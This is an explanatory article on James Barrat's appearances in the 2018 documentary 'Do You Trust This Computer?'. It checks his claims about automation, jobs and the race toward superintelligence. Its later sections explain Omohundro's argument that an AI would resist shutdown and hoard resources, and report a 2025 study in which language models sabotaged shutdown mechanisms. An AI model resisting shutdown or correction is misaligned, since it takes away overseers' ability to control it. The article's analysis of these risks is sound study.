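# James Barrat in the documentary Do You Trust This Computer? (2018)

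## The film and Barrat's part in it

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is a 78-minute American documentary about artificial intelligence (AI) that came out in April 2018. Chris Paine directed it, Mark Monroe wrote it and Paul Crowder edited it. The Film Collaborative's page for festival programmers, *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), lists 26 people who appear on screen. They include the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, the physicist Max Tegmark, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Jonathan Nolan, who helped run the television series *Westworld*. Another is James Barrat, an American documentary maker who had written *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013), a book for general readers about what could go wrong with advanced AI.

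Barrat's contribution relies on two terms, human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence means an AI more capable than humans, though speakers differ on how much more capable it must be. Barrat defines it in the film as "anything smarter than us", which would include a machine only slightly smarter than people. Musk speaks of an AI vastly smarter than any human and ultimately smarter than all humans combined. Barrat had used a stricter description a year earlier. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), an interview on a geology blog, he described superintelligent machines as "vastly more intelligent than we are", and intelligence as the ability to learn and to achieve goals in a variety of new environments.

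### Barrat before the film

Barrat had worked in television for more than twenty years, mostly on history, archaeology and natural science. He wrote episodes of National Geographic's *Explorer* and in 2004 created the pilot for the History Channel's *Digging for the Truth*, according to his biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. He wrote, produced and directed *The Gospel of Judas*, which set ratings records for the National Geographic Channel in 2006. *Extreme Cave Diving*, a 2009 film about the blue holes of the Bahamas, drew six million viewers on the American public broadcaster PBS. His later work includes a National Geographic special on the black pharaohs (2014) and *Spillover: Zika, Ebola and Beyond* (2016) for PBS, according to Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat*.

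Filmmaking also brought him to AI. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, dates this to 2000, when Barrat interviewed Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Barrat told Mountain Beltway that Kurzweil, like the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was "casually optimistic" about living alongside smarter machines. As Barrat remembered it, Clarke was less optimistic, reasoning that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, so smarter machines would steer it instead. The idea stayed with Barrat, and he began asking people who build AI what could go wrong.

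Barrat put the answers into a book because, he said, a good discussion of AI contains too much information for a film. In March 2017, while Paine's production was under way, he was considering turning the book, *Our Final Invention*, into a documentary, but said he was "a little skeptical about a film's power to influence this issue".

By then he was a public critic of the field. Musk had recommended the book in 2014, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported, and Barrat was lecturing to companies and colleges. His keynote at Purdue University was titled "Can We Coexist with Superintelligent Machines?" In Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* he summarized his thesis that people need a science for understanding superintelligent machines before sharing the planet with them, or the machines will take control.

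### How Paine made the film

Paine had made his name with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* in 2006 and followed it five years later with *Revenge of the Electric Car*. Accounts of how he came to AI differ, though all could be true. In The Film Collaborative's *Press Kit Do You Trust This Computer* (2018), Paine traces the idea to a moment about three years earlier, when he plugged his phone into his laptop, saw the question that became his title and realised that his answer was no. In *Q&A*, published by the student newspaper The Pitt News, he credited Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence. A profile of the cinematographer Thaddeus Wadleigh in the local paper Messenger Mountain News gives a third impetus, an open letter on AI that followed a symposium in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

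Barrat and his book do not appear in any of these accounts. Neither Paine nor Barrat seems to have described publicly how Paine chose Barrat or when the crew filmed him. Shooting took two and a half years, according to Messenger Mountain News, so the interview could have taken place at any time in that period.

Paine told The Pitt News that getting interviews with people at the top of the AI field was by far the hardest part of the work, partly because they did not want to seem overly cautious. He said most of those who agreed were believers in the technology who had built careers on it. This may help explain the choice of Barrat, who worked for no AI company and had less reason to hold back. The same is true of several others with large parts in the film, including Nolan and the *New York Times* journalist John Markoff.

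Paine combines interviews with footage of new machines and clips from old movies, according to the Los Angeles Times review *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018). Roger's Movie Nation's *Documentary Review* (2018) lists films including *Forbidden Planet*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* as sources of the clips. The film also includes news broadcasts and short street interviews. CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2018) notes that the experts are interviewed separately, with no panel discussions in which they might agree on what AI even is. When one speaker seems to answer another, the exchange was therefore usually created in editing. Paine's team spent a year editing the film, starting from hundreds of hours of interviews.

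### The nine passages

The best source for who says what is The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a written record of everything spoken in the film, divided into five reels. The list is labelled "Theatrical Cut" but undated, so it is not enough on its own to confirm that every line was in the April version. Two of Barrat's passages can be checked against a CleanTechnica article of 22 April, which quotes his remarks about Google and about "cognitive architectures" in nearly the same words. The dialogue list has "the kind of Manhattan Project" where the article has "kind of the Manhattan project", a difference small enough to be a transcription error.

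Reel one is mostly about data. After a montage of warnings and a few minutes on safer cars and better diagnosis, several speakers describe Google's search engine as AI that people use without noticing. Others explain how companies assemble intimate profiles from phones, purchases and playlists, with no legal requirement on how they use them. Markoff calls this the heart of the trust issue. Barrat's first passage comes next and shifts the film from what companies know about people to what they are building. He describes a "giant race" to make machines as smart as humans, with Google as the richest competitor. Tim Urban, who writes the website *Wait But Why*, then talks about Google's millions of servers. The entrepreneur Scott Phoenix follows with a more measured view, saying that Google's algorithms are largely technology from the 1980s.

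Reel two explains machine learning, in which computers work out patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It starts with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, then covers job losses and ends with robotic surgery. Five of Barrat's nine passages are in this reel.

Part of reel three covers robots that resemble people and software that reads people's emotions. In his one passage there, Barrat warns that people "impute motive into inanimate objects" and will "pay the price". The dialogue list misspells his name as "Barratt" in this passage. Four pages earlier in the list, he refers to a factory robot as "he". The rest of the reel covers autonomous weapons, and Barrat doesn't speak in it, although he had told Mountain Beltway that AI was already being weaponised.

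Reel four opens at a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the dangers of AI. It then covers Google's subsidiary DeepMind, the defeat of human champions at Go and poker, and superintelligence. Barrat speaks twice before the film turns to a brain operation, whether a machine could be conscious, and the Wright brothers' first flight.

Reel five, in which Barrat does not appear, covers the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, Microsoft's racist chatbot Tay, Facebook, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data in elections. Musk and others then propose that people merge with machines.

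| No. | Reel | Subject | Words | Speaker before | Speaker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Google and the race to human-level AI | 47 | Markoff | Urban |
| 2 | Two | Watson and the submarine | 54 | David Ferrucci | Ng |
| 3 | Two | Machines that outdo people | 43 | Ng | Ferrucci |
| 4 | Two | Baxter, a factory robot | 64 | Ferrucci | Sean Gourley |
| 5 | Two | Drivers and data-entry workers | 26 | Sebastian Thrun | Nolan |
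| 6 | Two | Rich and poor; white-collar work | 55 | Nolan | Gourley |
| 7 | Three | Treating machines as if they had motives | 29 | Shivon Zilis | Hiroshi Ishiguro |
| 8 | Four | From human-level AI to superintelligence | 37 | Musk | Tegmark |
| 9 | Four | Enthusiasts and loss of control | 37 | Musk | Members of the public |

The dialogue list gives no running times, so word counts are the best available measure of how much each person speaks. Barrat has about 390 words in nine passages, Musk has about 540 in 13, and Nolan has about 960 in 28, 16 of them in reel five. Barrat's passages average about 43 words, compared with 41 for Musk and 34 for Nolan.

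More than 60 per cent of Barrat's words are in reel two. Oddly, he says more about jobs (145 words in three passages) than about the race and superintelligence, the subject of his book (121 words in three passages). A viewer who knew nothing about him could easily take him for a commentator on employment.

### What the editing does

Paine's editing is most apparent in the second and third passages. Ferrucci, who led IBM's work on Watson, has just explained that a lot of language AI analyzes which words appear beside each other and builds no logical model of the world. Barrat then recounts that when someone asked Ferrucci whether Watson thinks, he replied, "does a submarine swim?" Barrat explains that submarine designers borrowed basic principles from fish and built something that goes farther and faster than any fish and carries a huge payload.

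The second half of the comparison, in which the fish are people, comes after ten passages by other speakers, seven of them Ng's. Ng recounts an experiment from the early days of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. His team ran a very large neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, on about a thousand computers and fed it YouTube videos for a week. Inside the network, they found one artificial neuron that had learned to detect human faces and, to their surprise, another that had learned to detect cats. A montage of cat videos plays, and Ng laughs at the memory.

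Barrat returns only then, and says that "it" is "all pretty innocuous when you're thinking about the future". But he says the machines now being made will "fly farther and faster than us" with a bigger payload, and nobody should expect them to be "warm and fuzzy". The repeated words make it very likely that he originally said this directly after the submarine remark. Its new place in the film makes it work as a rebuke to Ng's cat experiment, because "it" appears to mean the experiment and "warm and fuzzy" sounds like a joke about kittens. Ng, whose story was about how a network learns without labels, gets no chance to reply. Ferrucci speaks next and predicts that within three to five years a computer will learn to build understanding in a way "not unlike" the human mind.

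The meaning of passage nine also depends on what surrounds it in the film. It starts "When this happens", and it is unclear what "this" referred to in the interview. On screen, Musk has just put the chance of digital superintelligence within his lifetime at one hundred per cent, and shots of military testing in the United States, Russia and Korea follow. Barrat describes people so excited about a technology that they do not anticipate losing control of it. His remark is followed in the dialogue list by the note "Grid going down". Paine added the blackout, which Barrat does not predict in the passage.

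Other people in the film make some of the arguments most closely associated with Barrat. He had written in his book that films have "inoculated" the public against real concern about AI, as he reminded Mountain Beltway, and in reel one Nolan blames Hollywood in the same terms. Russell makes Clarke's point about intelligence and power when he tells the dinner guests that people owe everything they have to their intelligence and nothing to big teeth or claws. Barrat's biography in Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom* sums up *Our Final Invention* as a book about machines that "won't love us or hate us" and whose indifference could be fatal. Musk makes that point in the film by comparing humanity to an anthill in the path of a road. These ideas were common among people worried about AI, so the overlap isn't evidence of borrowing, but it does make Barrat's nine passages a poor guide to what he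 thought the main danger was.

The synopsis in Papercut Films' press kit for *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) ends with the question of whether AI will bring an age of unprecedented potential or "prove to be our final invention". The last three words match the title of Barrat's book, but neither Paine nor the production company connects the two. The phrase is hardly unique to Barrat. Tegmark, speaking right after passage eight, calls superhuman AI "the last invention we ever have to make". Barrat comes first in the press kit's cast list, which is alphabetical. He is not among the six "influential minds" promoted in the kit or the six interviewees Paine quotes in his *Director's Statement* of August 2018.

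## What Barrat said about jobs and inequality

Barrat makes five checkable claims in his three passages on work. According to the dialogue list from Papercut Films, he says that a factory robot called Baxter costs "about what a minimum-wage worker makes in a year" and will replace three such workers. He says that four million professional drivers in the United States are "unemployed soon" and that seven million data entry workers will be jobless. He also says that IBM's Watson does business analysis that used to cost $300 an hour, and that automation and AI will widen the divide between rich and poor. He gives no source on screen for his numbers.

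### Baxter and the minimum wage

Rethink Robotics, a Boston company co-founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, launched Baxter, a two-armed robot, in 2012. *Your next assembly lines may have Baxter robot doing pick-up* (Owano, 2012) gives its list price as $22,000 and describes it as a machine for dull jobs such as loading, sorting and packing.

Barrat was roughly right to compare Baxter's price to a year's pay at minimum wage. The federal minimum of $7.25 an hour comes to $15,080 for a year of 2,080 hours, so Baxter cost almost a year and a half of pay at that rate. Its price equals a year's pay at $10.58 an hour, and a few states, including Rethink's home state of Massachusetts, had a higher minimum than that by 2018.

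A $22,000 Baxter that replaces one worker earning the federal minimum wage, or $15,080 a year, pays for itself in about seventeen and a half months. If it replaces three, it saves $45,240 a year and pays for itself in just under six months. Budnick, a factory owner, had a more modest target than Barrat's. He told MIT Technology Review that he would buy a Baxter if it eliminated a single temporary worker, since he would then earn back the price in a year.

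Barrat says a robot can replace three people because robots "never get tired, they never take breaks". Skipping breaks saves only an hour or so a day, so to replace three people the robot would have to work three eight-hour shifts, at a person's pace, in a factory with enough for it to do at night. Rethink rated Baxter for 6,500 hours of operation. Three full-time workers put in 6,240 hours a year in total, so a Baxter doing all their work would last about twelve and a half months, compared with about three years on a single shift. Either way it replaces 6,500 hours of labour, worth $47,125 at the federal minimum wage. Replacing three people recovers the robot's price sooner but saves no more in total.

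The payback calculation also assumes that Baxter works as fast as a person. Brooks conceded in Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014) that it was a little slower at some jobs, but thought longer shifts could make up for it. At half a person's speed on a single shift, payback would take 35 months, nearly the robot's entire rated life, before counting set-up and repairs. Drives & Controls' *$22,000 robot for SMEs is `the first to apply common sense`* put the running cost at about $4 an hour over three years of eight-hour shifts, with no integration costs, but some buyers found the robot more trouble than that figure implies.

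*Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, explains why. A springy part between the motor and the arm in Baxter's joints made the robot cheap and safe to stand beside, but imprecise. Rethink had to look for customers who could tolerate the imprecision, which ruled out packaging and most assembly and left mainly loading and unloading other machines. Even at that work, the two Baxters that Rapid-Line, a Michigan metal fabricator, bought in 2015 missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Rapid-Line sold both robots when orders for the part they handled dropped.

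Barrat's remark that Baxter "can do almost anything we can do with our hands" was wrong, and the evidence was public before the film came out. The robot could lift about five pounds. Brooks told Xconomy that it was less dexterous than a person, had worse vision and "wasn't meant to replace a person".

Rethink had sold hundreds of Baxters by August 2013, according to MIT News, and it raised about $150 million from investors in total. It closed in October 2018, six months after the film's release, after sales fell short and a planned takeover collapsed at the last minute, according to The Robot Report. The German firm HAHN Group bought its intellectual property. Demaitre (2025) reported in *Rethink Robotics shuts down* that a later owner relaunched the company in September 2024 with different robots, which were not ready for sale, and that it had shut down again a year later.

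Baxter's failure doesn't refute Barrat's broader point about competition from machines. Universal Robots, a Danish rival, sold arms that started at around $50,000, more than twice Baxter's price, and ASME put the company's 2018 sales at nearly $250 million, up by about half in a year. An arm at that price pays for itself in 3.3 years if it replaces one worker on the federal minimum wage, and in 13 months if it replaces three. Barrat stressed price, but factories paid more for an arm that put a part in the same place every time because precision mattered more to them.

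### Four million drivers

Barrat's figure for drivers is sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2019) counted 4,088,870 motor vehicle operators in May 2018, a category that covers drivers of trucks, vans, buses, taxis and ambulances. Drivers of heavy trucks, delivery vehicles and taxis account for about 2.9 million of them. The count excludes the self-employed, and therefore most Uber and Lyft drivers, a group Sebastian Thrun discusses in the film.

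He may have taken the number from a forecast. The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Could Steal 300,000 American Jobs a Year, Goldman Sachs Says* cites about four million professional drivers in 2014, and the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* warned that a rapid switch to autonomous vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million jobs. Neither supports "soon", because the *Stick Shift* figure depends on a rapid switch and the Goldman Sachs losses would start in about 25 years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs*. The institute's table also lists only 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs as threatened, with most school bus drivers keeping theirs.

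The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) contains the latest full count, for May 2025. The changes below are approximate because the bureau revised its occupational categories between the two surveys.

| Employees in the United States | May 2018 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 144,733,270 | 155,495,730 | +7.4% |
| All motor vehicle operators | 4,088,870 | 4,365,780 | +6.8% |
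| Heavy truck drivers | 1,800,330 | 2,062,040 | +14.5% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 915,310 | 983,300 | +7.4% |
| Bus, taxi and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 886,180 | 851,750 | −3.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 174,930 | 127,080 | −27.4% |
| General office clerks | 2,972,930 | 2,464,940 | −17.1% |
| Financial clerks | 2,978,640 | 2,525,690 | −15.2% |

Drivers made up 2.8 per cent of employees in both years. Their median hourly pay rose by a third, from $17.85 to $23.74, slightly faster than the median for all workers. The bureau used to count chauffeurs with taxi drivers but now counts them with shuttle drivers, so the taxi figures can't be compared directly. The 2018 table lists 207,920 "taxi drivers and chauffeurs", while the 2025 table lists 41,050 taxi drivers and 248,530 shuttle drivers and chauffeurs.

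Each count pools three years of surveys, so a sudden fall would take time to appear. More recent data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover only the trucking industry and include its office staff, show no such fall. The industry had 1,466,300 employees in July 2026 and, by a preliminary count, 1,471,300 in October. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs running at an 8-year low* reports a decline in trucking payrolls, but the people it quotes blame years of flat freight rates.

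Driverless vehicles are already in commercial use. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by early 2026 was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in several American cities. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with no human driving. Most drivers who compete directly with robotaxis are self-employed, so payroll counts would be slow to show the harm to them.

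Barrat never said what "soon" meant, so a fair test has to give him a generous deadline but still require a large effect. Ten years from the film's release, April 2028, seems generous. If payroll driving jobs have fallen by half from their 2018 level by then, mainly because of self-driving vehicles, he was substantially right. That would require a loss of about 2.3 million jobs in the three years after May 2025, more than twice the yearly rate in the Goldman Sachs forecast. He will very probably have been wrong about the timing, but not about whether machines could do paid driving work.

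### Seven million people in data entry

The second total is much harder to defend. The bureau counted 174,930 data entry keyers in May 2018, so Barrat's seven million is forty times too high. Adding word processors and typists brings the count only to 228,060. Data USA's *Data entry keyers* gives a larger figure for 2014, 375,267, but that is still about a nineteenth of Barrat's number.

You can get near his total only by counting clerks for whom typing things into computers is just part of the job. Financial clerks, including bookkeepers and bank tellers, numbered 2.98 million in 2018. The bureau's group of "other" office support workers, most of them general office clerks, numbered 3.87 million, which already includes the keyers. The two groups total 6.85 million. Barrat may have had a definition like this in mind, but "seven million people do data entry" isn't a natural way to describe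 it.

Barrat was closer on the direction of change. The number of keyers fell by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2025, while total employment grew. Under the broad definition that gives a total close to his seven million, about 1.2 million jobs disappeared, or 17.5 per cent. AI can't be the main cause of the whole decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 147,170 keyers in May 2021, so more than half of their decline came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Online forms, which make customers type in their own details, are a likelier explanation for those years. The job losses also don't translate directly into unemployment, since some clerks retire and others move to different work.

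### Watson and white-collar work

By the time Barrat spoke, IBM had extended the Watson name from the *Jeopardy!* winner to a range of business products, including Watson Analytics, which it announced in 2014. A manager could upload a spreadsheet, ask a question in ordinary English and get charts and simple predictions. This is presumably the "business analytics" Barrat meant, and it is part of an analyst's job. The $300 figure is plausible only as what a consultancy charges. The bureau's average wage for management analysts was $54.71 an hour even in May 2025, when employers had almost 900,000 of them.

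As with Baxter, Barrat had chosen a product that didn't live up to its publicity. IBM later folded Watson Analytics into an older product, Cognos Analytics. In 2022 it sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health, its most ambitious attempt to apply the technology, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM still uses the Watson name for watsonx, a set of tools for building business software on language models, which it launched in 2023.

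The kind of work he described is now much more exposed to automation than Watson ever made it. The best available measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the paper met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

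The best of these agents fails on more than half the projects, and the index omits work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team. It also measures only what agents can produce, not how many people lose work as a result. But it is a closer match for Barrat's $300 analyst than an exam or a quiz show, because its projects are jobs that somebody paid a professional to do. His "right now" was premature in 2018 but would be a fair description in late 2026.

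### Rich and poor

Barrat's last claim combines automation in general with AI, and the evidence is stronger for automation in general. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attributed between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This finding is close to Barrat's claim, but it concerns industrial robots and conventional software.

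AI may work differently. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. AI narrowed the gap between workers in that one job, but the study can't show what happens to people whose jobs disappear, or who keeps the extra profit.

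The International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) combines household data with a model in which firms choose which tasks to automate. Earlier automation widened gaps in both wages and wealth. In the model, AI could narrow the wage gap because it displaces many highly paid workers, but the wealth gap still grows. People with high incomes own more shares and other capital, so they collect more of the returns when machines replace labour, and firms have the most to save by automating expensive work.

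Barrat predicts a wider divide between rich and poor, but replacing the $300-an-hour analyst in his example would at first bring high wages closer to the rest. American pay data show little movement in either direction so far. The average hourly wage was 34 per cent above the median in May 2018 and 37 per cent above it in May 2025. If Barrat is right about the rich and the poor, the evidence will probably appear first in who owns the machines and the companies that run them.

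## What Barrat said about the race to superintelligence

Barrat's six passages on AI itself form a single argument, though Paine spreads them over four reels. He says companies are racing to build machines as smart as people, and that those machines can outdo people without thinking as people do. People will misjudge the machines by reading human motives into them. Research will continue past human level to superintelligence, he says, and the people present when it arrives will be too excited to expect a loss of control. Barrat makes this argument in 247 words in the dialogue list from Papercut Films, and never explains why a superintelligence would hurt anyone.

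### The race and the submarine

Barrat compares Google's work on AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He says the company has the most money and talent and is buying AI and robotics firms. Google had bought several robotics companies in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. His description was slightly out of date by the film's release, because Google's parent company had agreed in June 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics, the best known of those robotics companies.

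The Manhattan Project comparison conveys scale but misleads about how an AI race works. One government ran that project and could have ended it, whereas in his book Barrat describes a race with nobody in charge. Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* includes a passage in which he borrows the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's comparison of the race to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could obliterate the other. Barrat adds that this one comes "without any commonsense brakes". Researchers work in secret, so nobody knows who is ahead and everybody assumes that someone else is. That would keep frightened companies in the race as well as confident ones, which is a better reason than Google's wealth to expect the race to continue.

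The submarine remark is meant to show what the racers are building, and the film delays its second half until after the cat videos. Ferrucci may well have given the answer that Barrat attributes to him, but the line is much older. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, told a conference in Austin, Texas, that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was dismissing the question as pointless and did not compare submarines with fish. In the same speech he mocked the "dogma" that "whatever we can do, machines can do it better and cheaper", which is close to the lesson Barrat draws. Barrat presents that lesson as what Ferrucci meant, but Ferrucci does not confirm it on screen.

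Whoever deserves credit for the submarine comparison, Barrat's version makes one good point, which is that a machine can beat a living thing at a task by doing it in a completely different way. Shortly before it, Scott Phoenix says that Watson doesn't understand its own answers and has no idea that water makes things wet. Barrat's comparison shows why viewers shouldn't find that lack of understanding reassuring.

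Barrat's submarine comparison supports a claim about what machines can do, but it has no bearing on whether people can control them, because a submarine has a crew that decides where it goes. He adds that the new machines "won't be warm and fuzzy", but this doesn't show that they would escape control. A tractor isn't warm and fuzzy either, and a lack of affection is not a reason to do harm.

### Reading motives into machines

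In the film, Barrat warns that people will treat machines like children or "surrogates" and will "pay the price", but he doesn't say what he means by that. He is more specific in his book *Our Final Invention*, where he describes two opposite mistakes: expecting a superintelligence to hate people like a film villain, and expecting it to love them because they made it. He argues that either mistake leads to wrong ideas about how to make a dangerous machine safe.

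Barrat himself finds the habit hard to avoid. In the same chapter he asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice and offering them a recipe for cheese torte in exchange for freedom. A few paragraphs later he concedes that role-playing with a superintelligence as if it were a person puts humans "at a huge disadvantage".

Survey results partly support Barrat's claim that "we can't help" seeing motives in machines. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports on a nationally representative US survey they ran in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. One in five is a lot of people, but fewer than Barrat's claim implies. However, the survey measured beliefs, and someone who believes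 that a chatbot feels nothing may still treat it as a friend.

Seeing minds in machines didn't make the public complacent either. In the 2023 survey, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If misreading machines does harm people, these answers don't suggest that the harm will come from trusting machines too much.

### Past human level

Barrat expects superintelligence because he predicts that no researchers will reach human-level AI and say "okay, let's stop research". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, gave a reason that depends much less on what researchers decide.

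In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a good guess about the neural networks behind today's AI.

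Good described the machine as the last invention people would ever need to make, a phrase that Barrat's title echoes and Tegmark uses in the film. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, Barrat points out that writers usually leave off the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

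*Our Final Invention* opens with an imagined intelligence explosion, in which scientists have built an AI, nicknamed the Busy Child, that rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 per cent more intelligent each time. Two days after passing human level, it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. These figures are consistent, because gains of 3 per cent multiply to a factor of 1,000 after about 234 rounds, and fitting that many rounds into two days allows about twelve minutes for each.

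The story assumes, however, that the next 3 per cent never gets harder to find. If each round took 3 per cent longer than the one before, the same thousandfold gain would take more than nine months. If the rounds lengthened any faster than that, the machine's progress would slow down. An explosion follows only if machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, though Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine.

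Good later changed his mind about welcoming such a machine. His 1965 paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. While researching the book, Barrat obtained a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 and apparently never made public. In it Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings," and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

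That note contains most of what Barrat says on screen about the race, in the words of Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Barrat mentions neither Good nor the explosion in the film, so viewers hear that AI will pass human level but not why it might then quickly go far beyond it.

### Why a superintelligence would do harm

An intelligence explosion would make a machine powerful, but not necessarily dangerous. In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat draws on the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro to explain the danger, and the book includes a chapter called "Four basic drives". Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted".

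His example is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard being switched off is a very bad outcome, and it will act to prevent it. More computing time, energy and matter would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care who already owns them. It will also protect the goal itself, since it would win fewer games if it stopped valuing chess. The robot needs no malice or love of life to do any of this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, although people at some of his lectures had stood up and screamed at him.

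Omohundro bases his view that machines would be so single-minded on an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A machine that could examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove inconsistencies like this. The more it removed, the more it would behave as if it were maximising a single score.

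Barrat defines superintelligence in the film, but it is Russell and Musk who explain, soon afterwards, why it might do harm. Russell imagines asking a machine to cure cancer and then finding that its method conflicts with "a lot of other things you care about". He doesn't describe the method, but experimenting on unwilling patients is an obvious possibility. Musk uses the example of an anthill to show that the machine needn't be hostile. Barrat makes the same point in his book with field mice, since farmers plough under their dens without hating the mice.

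These examples explain how a well-meant objective could lead to disaster, but not why people couldn't simply turn the machine off. Viewers of Russell's example might assume that doctors would notice the problem and pull the plug. Near the end of the film, Sean Gourley says that nobody could easily unplug a system distributed all over the planet, but that practical difficulty doesn't explain why a machine would resist being turned off. An article in Scientific American explains this with the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee, which has an incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee if it is "dead".

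### Whether the argument works

With Omohundro's step added, the argument supports the modest conclusion that people could lose control of machines if competition keeps research going, machines come to outperform people, the machines' objectives omit things people care about, and the machines have reason to resist correction. Barrat claims no more than this on screen, where he says that AI "can get out of control". The argument does not support Musk's statement that an AI with humanity in its way "will destroy humanity as a matter of course", or Barrat's claim in the book that human extinction is likely unless people prepare very carefully. The likelihood of extinction depends on how hard it is to counteract the drives, which none of these examples can show.

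The most serious objection is that having a goal does not make a machine pursue it by every possible means. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that a program's goals mean nothing outside its search space, the set of options it can consider. A chess program considers only moves on a board, so it can't plan to protect its power supply, however well it plays. In a 2013 review of Barrat's book, the psychologist Gary Marcus made the related point that the AI of the time had no such drives, though he conceded that machines' goals could change as they got smarter.

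This is a good answer to Omohundro's example if the robot only searches for chess moves. It is much weaker against present-day AI agents, which write code, run programs and change files, and so can act on the computer they run on. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave leading models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the work was finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task, even when instructed not to interfere. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 per cent of trials.

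The experiment shows that a model can treat shutdown as an obstacle even when nobody has told it to survive. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that models value their own existence. How often the behaviour occurred depended a good deal on the wording and placement of the instructions, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

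Some goals would also cause less trouble than others. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that an AI whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would have limited growth and power. Defenders of Omohundro's argument can accept this, because he made an exception for drives that designers counteract. But the exception means that his prediction about all advanced AI depends on an engineering question, whether developers can reliably counteract the drives in machines more capable than themselves.

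### The race in 2026

Barrat was right that the race would continue but wrong to single out Google. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic did not exist when the film came out. A race with several leaders is closer to the one Barrat describes in his book than to a Manhattan Project.

Machines have also begun to do some of the work Good had in mind, since AI developers now use their own models to write code for new ones. People still supervise that work, so the models are not designing their successors alone.

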